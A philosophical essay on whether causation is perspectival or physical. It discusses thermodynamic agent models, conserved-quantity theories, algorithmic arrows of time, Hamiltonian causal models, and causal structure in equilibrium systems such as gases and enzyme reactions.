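If a perspective is physical, we should be able to say what a system needs to have one. Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023), in *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, give a mathematical model of a very simple agent. The model starts with a source that emits one particle per time step towards a small hill. A high-energy particle gets over the hill and is lost along with its energy, while a low-energy particle rolls back and the source recovers it.

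The machine keeps two records. The action record a is 1 for a high-energy particle and 0 for a low-energy one. The sensor record s is 1 if a particle returns and 0 if none does. So s is always the opposite of a, a relation that logicians call NOT. At first, the machine emits both kinds with equal probability. After each step n, it updates p, the probability of emitting a high-energy particle:

p(n + 1) = p(n) × [1 − λ(1 − s(n))].

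Each time a particle fails to return, p falls by a fraction λ of its current value; otherwise it stays the same. With λ = 0.1, p drops from 50% to about 17% after ten lost particles and to about 6% after twenty. The machine wastes less and less energy, although it contains no concept of a particle or a hill.

This is causal learning only in a loose sense, because the machine has changed its behaviour without storing any prediction. The full model adds a component that does predict. The model has three parts, and each turns some useful energy into heat. In the table, *free energy* means roughly the energy available to do work.

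| Part | Before use | In use | Why it gives off heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Usually in its low-energy state | The world does work on it, and its free energy rises | It has to return to its ready state after each signal |
| Actuator | Usually in its high-energy state | It does work on the world, and its free energy falls | The agent has to restore its high-energy state |
| Learning machine | Settings spread over a wide range | Feedback narrows them to values that predict well | Each adjustment does work on its switches, which becomes heat |

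Milburn and colleagues illustrate the first two parts with a ratchet. In the sensor, an incoming particle knocks a hanging arm upwards and a catch holds it there. In the actuator, a wound spring holds the arm up until the agent releases the catch, and the falling arm knocks a particle outwards. Smaller particles constantly jostle both devices and sometimes flip them by accident, so errors are unavoidable. In the simplest calculation, a force reverses the bias ε that held the device ready. The device's average energy then rises in a sensor, or falls in an actuator, by E × tanh(|ε|/2), where E is the energy gap between the device's two states.

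The learning machine receives a copy of each action, predicts what the sensor will record, and adjusts its settings to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual record. For one action and one sensor, it needs only a weight w and a bias b. A negative w with b = 0 represents NOT, and a positive w represents "the sensor copies the action". If w is 0, the prediction does not depend on the action. That would be correct for a hill so high that every particle returned, or so low that none did. In those cases the agent's actions make no difference, so the agent has no effective strategy in Cartwright's sense.

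Milburn and colleagues argue that reducing error and reducing wasted energy amount to the same thing. This is clear for the particle source, where each mistake loses a particle. The general derivation is less convincing. It shows that the change in a switch's average energy is proportional to the change in its average error, but the sign depends on which output is correct, so better prediction need not always reduce wasted energy.

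The argument about direction does not depend on that equivalence. All three parts of the agent rely on processes that run one way, from usable energy to waste heat. The agent can therefore affect only what comes thermodynamically after its actuators act, and learn only about what comes before its sensors respond. Its model has to run from what it can set to what it can detect, in the direction of increasing entropy. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microstates a macrostate contains. Evans and colleagues accept that if entropy increased in opposite directions of time in two regions of the universe, agents in those regions would disagree about which events were causes.

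Milburn and colleagues go further and say that causal relations "just are" the internal settings of the learning machine. This is hard to accept, because whether the settings are right depends on how the particles and the hill behave, which is outside the machine. A machine with a negative w, for example, would be wrong if someone raised the hill until every particle came back. The model explains well how an agent could come to represent causal relations and why its representation has a direction in time, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing for the settings to represent.

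### Causes before there were agents

Clouds of gas collapsed under their own gravity and grew hot for billions of years before there was life on Earth. Anyone who holds that agents supply causes needs to explain whether the collapse caused the heating.

Evans and colleagues point out that their agent need not be human, which answers the complaint that the theory is centred on people. But they also say that the theory cannot describe causation where there is no agent at all, so this reply does not help with the clouds. The comparison with colour offers a better reply. Rust was red before there were eyes, provided "red" means that it would look red to eyes like ours. Similarly, the collapse heated the gas if an agent like us could have changed the temperature by changing the collapse. This saves the claim, but the claim is now true because of how the gas would have responded, much as in Woodward's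 account. Price thinks that the two accounts are closer than Woodward believes, but maintains that the "subjectivity" of his own "survives unscathed". The main subjective element left would be the direction of causation.

In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, Ismael (2023) argues that even the direction of causation has a basis outside agents. Ismael assumes that the universe began with very low entropy, which makes it almost certain that a footprint on a beach came from a foot and not from a chance movement of sand. The present macrostate and the low-entropy beginning together fix the past events that left such traces. A small change now, whether a person or a falling rock makes it, therefore makes no difference to the probability of those events. No comparable condition holds at the other end of time, so the change can affect what happens later.

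This asymmetry exists only at the level of macrostates. A bizarre grouping of microstates could in principle reverse it, so perhaps the arrow comes from our coarse senses. Ismael replies that animals perceive macrostates for a reason. Tracking molecules would take energy and would seldom improve predictions, since a stray molecule from outside could upset them. A turbine turns in the direction of the current, but it also exists because there was a current to exploit. Ismael thinks the same is true of agents and the increase of entropy.

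This reply answers the objection about the clouds better than the others do, but it gives up the claim that agents supply causes. On this view, agents notice and use a pattern that was already there. Ismael still calls the position a thoughtful form of perspectivalism, because which real patterns a creature sees depends on its way of looking. The argument also has a gap, because it works best for events that left traces. A gas that spread evenly through its cylinder hours ago has no macroscopic trace of which half it started in, so it is less clear why present changes can't affect that fact.

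### Whether acting is already causing

Explaining causes through agents seems circular, because to act is to bring something about, and that sounds like causing it. Russell noticed that saying a volition "operates" only when it causes what the person wills relies on the notion of cause that is under attack. Norton also considers definitions in terms of manipulation circular, but he thinks this does little harm because people can recognise causal processes without a definition, by their likeness to human actions such as pushing over a pile of stones.

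Agency theorists can reply that people learn what acting is by doing it, as they learn what red is by seeing it. This would explain how a child could acquire the idea of a cause without already having it, an explanation interventionism doesn't offer. But acting could still be a kind of causation even if people learn what it is by doing it.

The model of Milburn and colleagues seems to offer a stronger reply because it describes an agent in terms of energy, entropy and correlated records. But judging whether the machine has learned correctly still requires causal conditions. Suppose the hill is normally so low that every particle gets over it, but occasionally a disturbance both makes the source emit a low-energy particle and raises the hill. In the records, low-energy particles always return, so the machine will learn that emitting one brings it back. If the machine later emits one without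 the disturbance, the particle will go over the low hill and be lost.

Excluding such cases requires that nothing that sets the source also moves the hill. This is one of Woodward's causal conditions on an intervention. Emitting particles at random helps only if "random" means unaffected by whatever moves the hill. So the machine can learn without having a concept of cause, but an explanation of why its learning succeeds still uses one. A perspectivalist could say that these further causal facts hold only from the viewpoint of whoever describes the machine, but then the model has not explained where that viewpoint comes from.

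## The view that causes are physical processes with a direction in time

When one gas molecule hits another, the collision does not seem to depend on anyone's viewpoint or on what anyone could have done instead. The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe took cases like this as their model of causation. In their view, a physical process connects a cause to its effect, so a theory of causation has to explain which processes can do this.

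In some processes, the earlier stages do not cause the later ones. If someone turns a laser quickly enough, its spot can cross a distant wall faster than light, but the laser produces the spot at each place, and the spot at one place does not produce the spot at the next. Salmon at first proposed that a causal process is one that can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. But shadows can seem to carry marks too. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, describes a truck that dents its roof on a branch. The truck's shadow meets the branch at the same moment, changes shape and keeps the new shape.

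Salmon and Dowe therefore replaced marks with *conserved quantities*, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose totals never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* gives Dowe's two definitions:

- A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is a meeting of such paths at which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

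A shadow has a shape and a speed but no energy or momentum, so it is not a causal process. The laser spot is harder to exclude, because the lit patch of wall does have energy. Dowe replies that the energy belongs to the wall and not to the spot. Salmon objects that Dowe relies on objects staying the same over time without explaining what makes them the same. When two identical quantum particles collide, physics does not settle which outgoing particle is which incoming one. Salmon instead requires a process to transmit its quantity, which means keeping a fixed amount of it between interactions with no outside supply. The spot does not meet this requirement, because the laser has to keep supplying it.

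### From two molecules to a whole gas

Suppose a molecule moving at 400 metres per second collides head-on with an identical one at rest, with no loss of total kinetic energy. The first stops and the second moves off at the same speed. Each flight is a causal process, and the collision is a causal interaction in which the first molecule transfers all its momentum to the second. This description needs no list of variables or comparison with other actions.

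The conserved quantity theory needs a definition of "conserved". Energy stays constant only in a closed system, and Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, points out that a closed system seems to be one that doesn't interact causally with anything outside it, which would make the theory circular. The philosopher Sungho Choi answers with a definition that mentions only amounts: a system is closed unless a change in the amount inside exactly balances a change in the amount outside.

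The theory has more trouble with a whole gas. One mole contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, which collide constantly, so chains of exchanges soon connect nearly every molecule with nearly every other. A complete map of these chains would be accurate, but it would bring back Russell's problem that everything in the earlier state could count as the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* considers a gas that expands into a larger container at constant temperature. Nobody could trace all the molecules, and physicists who derive the gas's behaviour use the distribution of velocities instead. Even a complete trace would omit the important fact that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same final pressure.

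Salmon lets practical purposes set the level of analysis. The flight of a baseball can count as one process even though the ball hits countless air molecules. This works because no single collision changes the ball's momentum much. In a gas, no single molecule stands out as the baseball does, and the theory does not explain why pressure and volume are the right quantities to track.

### Prevention

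The wall in the cylinder poses a different problem. The gas molecules are already moving, and the wall stops them from entering the empty half. Removing the wall prevents it from stopping them, but does not push them. No energy or momentum need pass from the wall to the molecules that later fill the empty half, so on the conserved-quantity theory, removing the wall does not cause the gas to spread.

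Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, accepts verdicts of this kind and calls such cases *quasi-causation*. Event A prevents event B if A interacts with some process that would otherwise have caused B. For example, bumping a pool table can prevent a ball from reaching the pocket. An omission quasi-causes B if some process causes B and the omitted act would have interfered with that process.

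Dowe argues that intuition is a poor guide to what counts as causation. Most people would say that holding someone's head under water causes that person's death, although it works by keeping oxygen from them. Few would say that they caused the death of some penguins by not flying to the Antarctic to stop a shark. Dowe classes both cases as quasi-causation. He adds that people often cannot tell causation from quasi-causation, and seldom need to, because the two serve equally well in explanations and decisions.

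The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer uses that last point against Dowe, arguing that if quasi-causation does everything people want from causation, perhaps it deserves the name. Schaffer also objects, as *Causal Processes* reports, that Dowe has to say what *would have* caused B in situations that never occurred, while Dowe's theory covers only causation in the actual world. I think both objections have force in the case of the cylinder. Someone who wants the gas to spread needs to know about the wall, and the wall matters because of what would have happened had it stayed.

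### Chalk on a billiard ball

Even when a process connects two events, it may carry things that make no difference to the outcome. In Hitchcock's example, a player chalks her cue, some of the chalk rubs off on the white ball, and the white ball knocks the black one into a pocket. The same processes and interactions carry the chalk and the momentum, but only the momentum explains why the black ball goes in. Looking only at conserved quantities doesn't solve the problem, because the white ball also carries electric charge and spin, which Hitchcock considers irrelevant to where the black ball ends up.

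Dowe replies by tracing a thread between particular quantities. The thread can pass from one quantity to another only at an interaction where both change under a single law. Suppose a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge that doesn't affect its path, and then hits another ball. No interaction links its charge to its momentum, so the charging is irrelevant to the collision. This is a good answer for charge, but to apply it to chalk, someone would first have to restate "having chalk on it" as an amount of some conserved quantity. That looks even harder for a property such as being pregnant, which features in Salmon's own stock example of irrelevance, a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant.

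Salmon eventually conceded the point and concluded that an explanation needs both a connecting process and *statistical relevance*, meaning that the cause changes the probability of the effect. Windows often break when baseballs hit them but seldom when only shouts reach them. Comparing these probabilities brings his theory much closer to interventionism, but the connecting process still helps identify the actual cause. If a stray bullet shatters the window just before the ball arrives, the ball never touches the glass and so does not break it, even though the window would have broken without the bullet.

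### Where a direction could come from

Nothing so far distinguishes causes from effects. In a film of the collision run backwards, the second molecule hits the first and transfers the same momentum to it. In his earlier definition, Salmon wrote of transmission "from A to B". When Dowe pointed out that this assumed a direction, Salmon changed the wording to "between A and B". Both thought the direction had to come from something else, such as the increase of entropy or the patterns that common causes leave. Since the laws are reversible, one possible source is the relation between the laws and a system's initial state.

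*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) makes this idea precise using the length of computer programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(s) of a bit string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Two strings are *algorithmically independent* if knowing the shortest program for one does not help to shorten the program for the other.

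Their postulate is that a system's initial state s is independent of the rule D that turns it into a later state, provided that the preparation of s involved no knowledge of D. Suppose that there are finitely many possible states and that D never leads two of them to the same result. Then, ignoring a fixed number of bits:

1. Because s and D are independent, knowing D does not shorten the description of s. So K(s) = K(s | D), where the bar means "given".
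2. Anyone who knows D can work out s from D(s) and the other way round. So K(s | D) = K(D(s) | D).
3. Extra information never makes a description longer. So K(D(s) | D) ≤ K(D(s)).

Together these give K(s) ≤ K(D(s)). If we define a microstate's entropy as its complexity, as the physicist Charles Bennett proposed, entropy cannot decrease.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a block of particles that fills the left half of a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The block's height and width describe the state almost completely and take about 19 bits. Describing a typical scattered arrangement of the same particles takes about a million bits. Under the theorem, the block can scatter, but a scattered arrangement of high complexity cannot gather into the block unless the rule and the arrangement match each other. Gyenis's second box of gas, with its reversed velocities, has such a match. Its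 molecules look disordered, but whoever prepared them copied the result of running the laws for a certain time, so the state contains information about that time.

The theorem gives only a weak arrow of time. If the same simple rule applies at every step, one can describe the scattered particles as "the left half full, after t steps". For a million steps, t takes only about 20 bits to write down, so complexity rises far less than the entropy physicists ascribe to a spreading gas. The direction also depends on assuming that the initial state is independent of the laws. If *final* states were independent of the laws instead, the same proof would show that entropy cannot decrease towards the past. Janzing and colleagues justify their postulate by assuming that algorithmic dependence always has a causal origin. They therefore connect the direction of causation with that of entropy, but do not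 derive the direction of causation from something that has no direction.

The connection is still useful because it suggests how to find the direction of a process from data. In another of their examples, particles fly towards an uneven wall and bounce back, crossing a line at height x on the way in and y on the way out. Only the outgoing heights carry information about the wall. Suppose that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that y = x². The outgoing particles are then concentrated near 0, with density 1/(2√y). This density equals the slope of √y, the function that gives x from y, which would be a strange coincidence if y came first. To infer the direction, one averages the logarithm of the slope over the particles and chooses the direction for which the average is negative. Here it is about −0.31 from x to y and +0.31 from y to x. Looking for increasing entropy in the heights would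 give the wrong direction, because the outgoing heights are less evenly spread than the incoming ones.

### Putting the causal structure into the energy

Rancati, Welling and Locatello (2026), in *Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models*, combine physical processes with interventions. In mechanics, the *Hamiltonian* H is a function that gives the energy of every possible state. Hamilton's equations turn it into motion: for a position q and its momentum p,

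dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

A Hamiltonian causal model never changes these equations. It represents causal structure by the way in which H divides into parts.

In one example, a row of beads sits in a liquid. A spring ties each bead to its own movable anchor, and other springs join neighbouring beads. The variable Xᵢ is the position of bead i, and the liquid around that bead is its *bath*, which nobody observes. H is the sum of the baths' own energies and three further terms for each bead. A control λᵢ, which can vary over time, affects only the terms for bead i.

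| Term for bead i | What it describes | What an intervention could do |
|---|---|---|
| Own energy | The spring to its anchor | Move the anchor |
| Coupling to other variables | The springs to other beads | Stiffen or loosen a spring |
| Coupling to its bath | Contact with the liquid | Shield the bead from the liquid |

In an ordinary structural causal model, an intervention deletes an equation, and it was hard to see what that would mean for a gas. Here an intervention changes the energy function, which has a clear physical meaning. For example, the wall in the cylinder is an energy barrier. Removing the wall lowers the barrier, and the molecules keep obeying the same laws.

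The baths take the place of noise. The beads and liquid together move deterministically, and their motion looks random only because nobody knows the exact starting state or sees the liquid. The baths start out independent of one another, and no bath touches two beads, which rules out hidden common causes. They are large enough to stay at a constant temperature. When the baths are very large and the beads very light, each bead moves towards lower energy while the liquid pushes it at random. Rancati and colleagues recover ordinary structural causal models as a special case in which the probabilities no longer change. The framework directly covers only systems whose forces derive from an energy function.

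Xⱼ has a *causal effect* on Xᵢ if two permitted schedules for λⱼ, with all other controls the same, lead to different probability distributions over the whole trajectory of Xᵢ. Comparing whole trajectories matters because a bead can reach the same final position by different routes.

A direct cause, or *parent*, of Xᵢ is a variable that appears in the coupling term for Xᵢ. One test for parents uses the work that an intervention does. Changing only λ₂ does work at the rate (∂H/∂λ₂)(dλ₂/dt). Suppose λ₂ controls the strength of a link with energy λ₂cx₁x₂, where c is a constant. The work rate is then cx₁x₂ × dλ₂/dt. If c is not 0, this rate depends on x₁, so X₁ is a parent of X₂. The test requires an intervention that affects the link. It also requires knowing H, which is already enough to identify the parents.

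*Entropy production* can be estimated from data by comparing the experiment with a second run, in which the control schedule is reversed and the recording is played backwards. A trajectory's entropy production is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the original experiment to its probability in the backwards recording. If the trajectory is 100 times as probable in the original, its entropy production is ln 100, or about 4.6. The average over trajectories is never negative, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. A version of entropy production can also be calculated from the trajectory of a single variable. If a change in λⱼ alters the average for Xᵢ, then Xⱼ has a causal effect on Xᵢ. Xⱼ can also affect Xᵢ without changing this average, because different distributions of trajectories can have the same average entropy production.

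### What the simulations found

Rancati and colleagues first simulated two systems in which a common measure of causal effect should come out as zero, although the interventions differ.

| | Same end, different routes | Same pulses, opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| System | Ten linked oscillators, like the beads | Three variables, one of them an intermediary |
| Interventions compared | The first anchor moves steadily from 0 to 1, or goes to 4 and comes back to 1 | A pulse on the first variable and then the second, or the reverse |
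| Simulated trajectories | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Common measure (95% interval) | Difference in final position: −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.012) | Difference in the total over time: 0.002 (−0.062 to 0.067) |
| Difference in entropy production | −0.366 | −0.417 |

A neural network estimated the entropy production, and the differences were far larger than the variation between training runs. But in the first experiment the network received data only from the oscillator whose anchor was moving, so the result shows that entropy production can distinguish two ways of driving an oscillator, but not that one oscillator influenced another. A simpler measure would also have worked, since the anchor's average position was 0.5 on one schedule and 2.25 on the other. Rancati and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of whole trajectories could detect such differences, but they value entropy production for its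 physical meaning.

They then tried to identify parents in random networks of 15 variables, most of which contained feedback loops. They tested ten networks for each of three kinds of energy function. In each network, they chose one target variable and compared simulations in which its control stayed fixed with others in which the control slowly increased. They counted a variable as a parent of the target if its entropy production responded by more than a tenth of the largest response. For one kind of energy function, the method found 95.5% of the true parents on average, and 80% of the variables it picked were true parents. The test relies on net flows of probability, so it can fail when these vanish, as they do at equilibrium.

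This method finds parents because they respond to an intervention on their child. A spring pulls on both its ends, so tightening it moves both beads. By the definitions of Rancati and colleagues, X₁ can therefore be a parent of X₂ while X₂ has a causal effect on X₁. The method could not work in the logic circuit, where forcing B2 to 1 does not change the inputs.

### Maxwell's demon

Interventions in a causal model usually require no physical resources. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined one in which a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, watches the molecules in a cylinder and operates a small door in the dividing wall. In one version, it opens the door for molecules coming from the right and shuts it against those coming from the left. Eventually all the gas is on the left, although nobody has compressed it. With 100 molecules, the volume of possible microstates has shrunk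 by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

Rancati and colleagues treat the demon as a feedback intervention, in which the demon sets the door according to what it has observed. The intervention is possible, but the calculation is incomplete because it leaves out the entropy produced by the demon's use of information. The sensor in the model of Milburn and colleagues similarly gave off heat each time it returned to its ready state.

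The theorem of Janzing and colleagues helps explain how the demon can lower the entropy of the gas. The door's movements are part of the rule that governs the gas, and they depend on where the molecules are. The rule and the gas's initial state are therefore not independent, so the theorem does not rule out a fall in the gas's entropy. If the system includes the demon, the initial state of the whole system can again be independent of the laws, and the theorem then applies to the gas and the demon together.

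Hamiltonian causal models allow feedback as long as each action uses only information already available. The simulations, however, fixed every schedule in advance, so they did not measure the resources a controller needs to obtain and use information.

### The interventions that the model permits

Rancati and colleagues take the set of permitted schedules as given, so the framework does not determine which interventions are available. They cite the phenomenological causality of Janzing and Garrido Mejia as precedent. The modeller also specifies how the energy is divided.

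The direction of an arrow depends on which variable the modeller assigns the control to. The link with energy λ₂cx₁x₂ belongs to X₂ because λ₂ controls it, so X₁ is the parent. If the modeller assigned the same control to X₁ and called it λ₁, the energy, the forces and every trajectory would stay the same, but the arrow would run from X₂ to X₁. There would be a reason to assign the control to X₂ if it also moved the second bead's anchor, but if it only sets the strength of the spring, the motion of the beads doesn't favour either assignment.

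## Whether a gas at equilibrium has a causal structure

Like the motion of the two beads, the ideal gas law favours no direction of causation. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas at *equilibrium*, when these quantities have stopped changing:

PV = nRT.

A gas at equilibrium still responds when someone heats or compresses it, so it seems to have some causal structure.

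### Halving the volume

One mole of gas at 300 K and 100 kPa fills about 24.9 litres. If the volume halves, the final pressure depends on the set-up.

| Set-up | Final pressure | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| A water bath keeps the gas at 300 K | 200 kPa | 300 K |
| Insulation stops heat from leaving | 317 kPa | 476 K |
| A fixed weight rests on a free piston | 100 kPa | 150 K |

The figures for the insulated cylinder assume slow compression of a monatomic gas such as helium. The work of pushing the piston warms the gas, and PV^(5/3) stays constant, so halving the volume multiplies the pressure by 2^(5/3), or about 3.17. Under the free piston, an experimenter can't set the volume directly and has to cool the gas until the piston has sunk halfway.

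At 12.5 litres, the gas law implies only that the pressure in kilopascals will be two-thirds of the temperature in kelvins, which is true in all three cases. The instruction "set the volume to 12.5 litres" is therefore incomplete until one adds what stays fixed. Woodward's conditions on an intervention do not specify this, because they require other causes of the pressure to stay fixed only if those causes are not on the path from volume to pressure. In the water bath, the temperature has to stay at 300 K. In the insulated cylinder, compression raises the pressure partly by raising the temperature, so the temperature is on the path and may change. One already needs to know part of the causal structure to know which case applies.

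Heating the gas from 300 K to 600 K doubles its pressure if a pin holds the piston in place, but doubles its volume if the piston is free to move.

### Several graphs for one law

In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to infer causal direction from equations that don't specify it. His method adds an equation for each quantity that something outside the system fixes, then orders the quantities by which must be solved for first. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, applies this *causal ordering* to the gas. With a heat bath and a pinned piston, T and V come first and P follows from them, so the graph is T → P ← V. If the piston is free instead, the weight fixes P, and the graph is T → V ← P. In the insulated cylinder, V comes first, then T, then P, so volume affects temperature, whereas with the free piston temperature affects volume. No graph without loops can include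 all these arrows. Simon's method requires some causal knowledge to begin with, since someone has to know which quantities the surroundings fix.

Weinberger defends the arrow from P to V under the free piston as a claim only about values at equilibrium. The weight alone determines the equilibrium pressure, and the equilibrium volume depends on that pressure and on the temperature. The arrow may look wrong because, before the gas reaches equilibrium, an extra weight first pushes the piston down and the smaller volume then raises the pressure.

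Hausman, Stern and Weinberger (2014) argue in *Systems without a Graphical Causal Representation* that the graphs cannot be combined by including the set-up as a variable. They describe a cylinder of gas in a bath at constant temperature, with a weight W on the piston and a catch X. When X is 1, 2 or 3, the catch locks the piston at one of three heights, and X affects the volume V, which affects the pressure P. When X is 0, the piston floats, and W affects P, which affects V.

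The catch reverses the arrow between P and V. More commonly, one variable only changes the strength of another's effect. A power cut, for example, stops a switch from affecting a light but does not make the light affect the switch. Flipping the catch back restores the earlier relations, so the catch does not destroy a mechanism as overstretching a spring does. A timer could operate the catch, so the problem doesn't depend on having an experimenter.

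Hausman and colleagues also consider a graph that includes every arrow that holds for at least one value of X. It has arrows in both directions between P and V, although only one of them is active at a time. The graph doesn't show that releasing the catch will make W start to affect P.

A possible reply is to put the catch into the equations, but they can still give the wrong pressure when something else holds the piston. When X is 0, P equals the pressure that balances the weight and V equals nRT/P. Otherwise, V equals the locked volume and P equals nRT/V. These equations have the right solution for every position of the catch. But suppose the piston is floating at 24.9 litres and someone pins it at half that volume without touching the catch. The intervention replaces the equation for V and leaves the one for P, which still gives 100 kPa, although the true pressure is 200 kPa.

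### Letting a system settle before or after intervening

The wrong prediction about the pin is an instance of a general problem that Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, identified. Dash starts from a model of the cylinder while it is still changing. The volume and temperature determine the pressure, which pushes the piston up. The difference between this push and the weight determines the piston's acceleration, and so its velocity and later its height. Yumi Iwasaki and Simon had shown in 1994 how to derive the graph of a settled system from such a model. In Dash's version, one takes three steps:

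1. Set the velocity and acceleration to zero and remove them from the model.
2. Delete the equations that calculate height from velocity and velocity from acceleration.
3. Find the causal ordering of the equations that remain.

At equilibrium, the equation for acceleration becomes the condition that the forces balance, which determines the pressure. The gas law, which previously determined the pressure, now determines the volume.

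Dash asks whether intervening on this settled model gives the right answer. Suppose again that someone pins the piston so that the gas has half its original volume. Letting the model settle and then setting V gives 100 kPa, because the weight still determines P in the settled model. Setting V in the changing model and then letting it settle gives 200 kPa, which is correct. The pin stops the feedback that brought the piston to its resting height, and the settled model depends on that feedback but doesn't represent it.

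Sometimes there is no settled state to predict. If something held the force on the underside of the piston at a value that did not match the weight, the piston would keep accelerating, but the settled model would still predict a new height. Dash also showed in simulations that a graph learned from settled data can have the same fault.

Weinberger doesn't think this discredits the settled graph. Pulling the pin out, which Weinberger calls "letting go", is as much an action as inserting it. The free-piston graph can't predict the effect of inserting the pin, just as the pinned-piston graph can't predict the effect of removing it. Only the first failure shows up as a false prediction, because the do-notation can represent holding a variable but not releasing it. Weinberger considers each graph adequate for its own set-up.

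This is persuasive for the cylinder, where the pin is visible. It helps less when all the data come from a settled system whose workings are unknown. The graph does not show which variables one has to leave alone. Weinberger (2025) also worries about this limitation in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*.

### An enzyme reaction that no structural model captures

Even with the set-up fixed, a structural causal model may not be able to represent the settled state. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, prove this for a common chemical reaction. An enzyme E binds to a substrate S and forms a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product Q and frees the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate k₀, and product flows out. If the letters also stand for concentrations, then

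dS/dt = k₀ − k₁SE + k₋₁C

dE/dt = −k₁SE + (k₋₁ + k₂)C

dC/dt = k₁SE − (k₋₁ + k₂)C

dQ/dt = k₂C − k₃Q.

The rates for E and C add to zero, so the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes. In their simulations, Blom and colleagues used k₀ = 0.4, k₋₁ = 0.3, k₁ = 1, k₂ = 1.1 and k₃ = 0.5. Their formulas then give the following settled values, marked with a star, for two starting totals.

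| Intervention | Starting total enzyme of 1 | Starting total enzyme of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | S* = 0.80, E* = 0.64, C* = 0.36 | S* = 0.31, E* = 1.64, C* = 0.36 |
| Hold S at 1 | E* = 0.58, C* = 0.42 | E* = 1.17, C* = 0.83 |
| Hold E at 1 | S* = 0.51, C* = 0.36 | S* = 0.51, C* = 0.36 |
| Hold C at 0.5 | No equilibrium | No equilibrium |

C* depends on the starting total when S is held fixed, but S* does not when E is held fixed. When C is held at 0.5, S − E keeps falling by 0.15 per unit of time, so the system never settles.

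The proof that no structural causal model over S*, E*, C* and Q* gets all of this right works as follows:

1. Hold E, C and Q at chosen values. S then settles at (k₀ + k₋₁C)/(k₁E), wherever it started. In a structural model, the interventions have replaced every equation except the one for S, so that equation has to be S* = (k₀ + k₋₁C*)/(k₁E*).
2. Holding every variable except E, and then doing the same for C and Q, forces the other equations in the same way. They are E* = (k₋₁ + k₂)C*/(k₁S*), C* = k₁S*E*/(k₋₁ + k₂) and Q* = (k₂/k₃)C*.
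3. None of these equations contains the starting amounts. Noise terms cannot bring them in either, because each equation has to give the same value whatever the starting amounts were.
4. With no intervention, the settled state does depend on the starting total. But the values for a total of 1 and those for a total of 2 satisfy all four equations, so the model cannot determine which state will occur.

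An earlier method by Mooij and others gives a correct structural model for systems that reach the same equilibrium from any starting point. But the enzyme reaction has a range of possible equilibria, and the conserved total determines which one it reaches.

The theorem also depends on which interventions people can perform. Blom and colleagues show that if nobody can intervene on the complex C, an ordinary structural model of S, E and Q is enough. The equation for free enzyme becomes E* = (k₋₁ + k₂) × total/(k₋₁ + k₂ + k₁S*), which does contain the starting total. So one could avoid the problem by assuming that no experimenter can control C. That may be reasonable for a short-lived complex, but the assumption is about what laboratories can do rather than about the reaction.

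### Constraints that switch on and off

Blom and colleagues propose *causal constraints models* as a replacement. A causal constraint consists of an equation and a list of the interventions under which the equation holds. A structural equation for X is the special case that holds unless someone intervenes on X. For example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price, in which case there may be a shortage or a glut.

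For the enzyme reaction, the causal constraints model includes the constraint that C* + E* equals the starting total, which holds unless someone intervenes on C or E. It also includes the constraint that S* − E* equals its starting value, which applies only when someone holds C fixed and does not intervene on S or E. With both constraints, the model has exactly one solution whenever the reaction settles and none when it does not. The same approach works for predator and prey populations that rise and fall forever. A structural model would give steady population sizes that are never reached, while a causal constraints model can correctly have no solution.

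The gas law is simpler, because it holds at equilibrium under every intervention. For the fixed-volume gas that Blom and colleagues consider, a structural model needs one copy of the law to calculate pressure from temperature and another to calculate temperature from pressure. If someone sets both, the chosen values replace both copies, and the model allows any combination. For one mole in 24.9 litres, it would allow 300 kPa at 300 K, which is impossible. A causal constraints model keeps a single copy of the law and has no solution for that combination.

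This describes better what the law rules out, but it does not predict what will happen. If the volume is also a variable and someone halves it, the single constraint allows every outcome in the table of set-ups. Choosing between them requires further constraints for the bath, the insulation or the weight. Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system whose equations of motion have unique solutions. However, their general proof uses one constraint for each set of variables that someone might hold fixed, so the model amounts to a list of answers. Their more compact method starts from the differential equations and conserved quantities. In 2018, these models also had no graphical form.

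### A direction that comes from the experiment

In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Kalinin (2026) proposes storing the gas law without arrows and adding them only when someone describes an experiment. Kalinin calls a law stored this way a *causal zero*. To "activate" it, one names a *driver*, which the experimenter sets, and a *target*, which responds. The target gets an equation and an arrow from each of the law's other variables, and the usual rules for interventions then apply.

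The target must be named as well as the driver, because one equation can determine only one unknown. With V as the driver, halving the volume gives a pressure of 200 kPa if P is the target and T stays at 300 K, but a temperature of 150 K if T is the target and P stays at 100 kPa. In the insulated cylinder, P and T both respond, and a single activation of the gas law cannot determine both. A second law, that TV^(2/3) stays constant, is needed to give the temperature, and the gas law can then give the pressure.

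Activation also has to meet three conditions. The law must be solvable for the target, the chosen values must be compatible with the rest of the model, and the target must not already affect any variable that will now affect it. If it did, the new arrows would create a loop.

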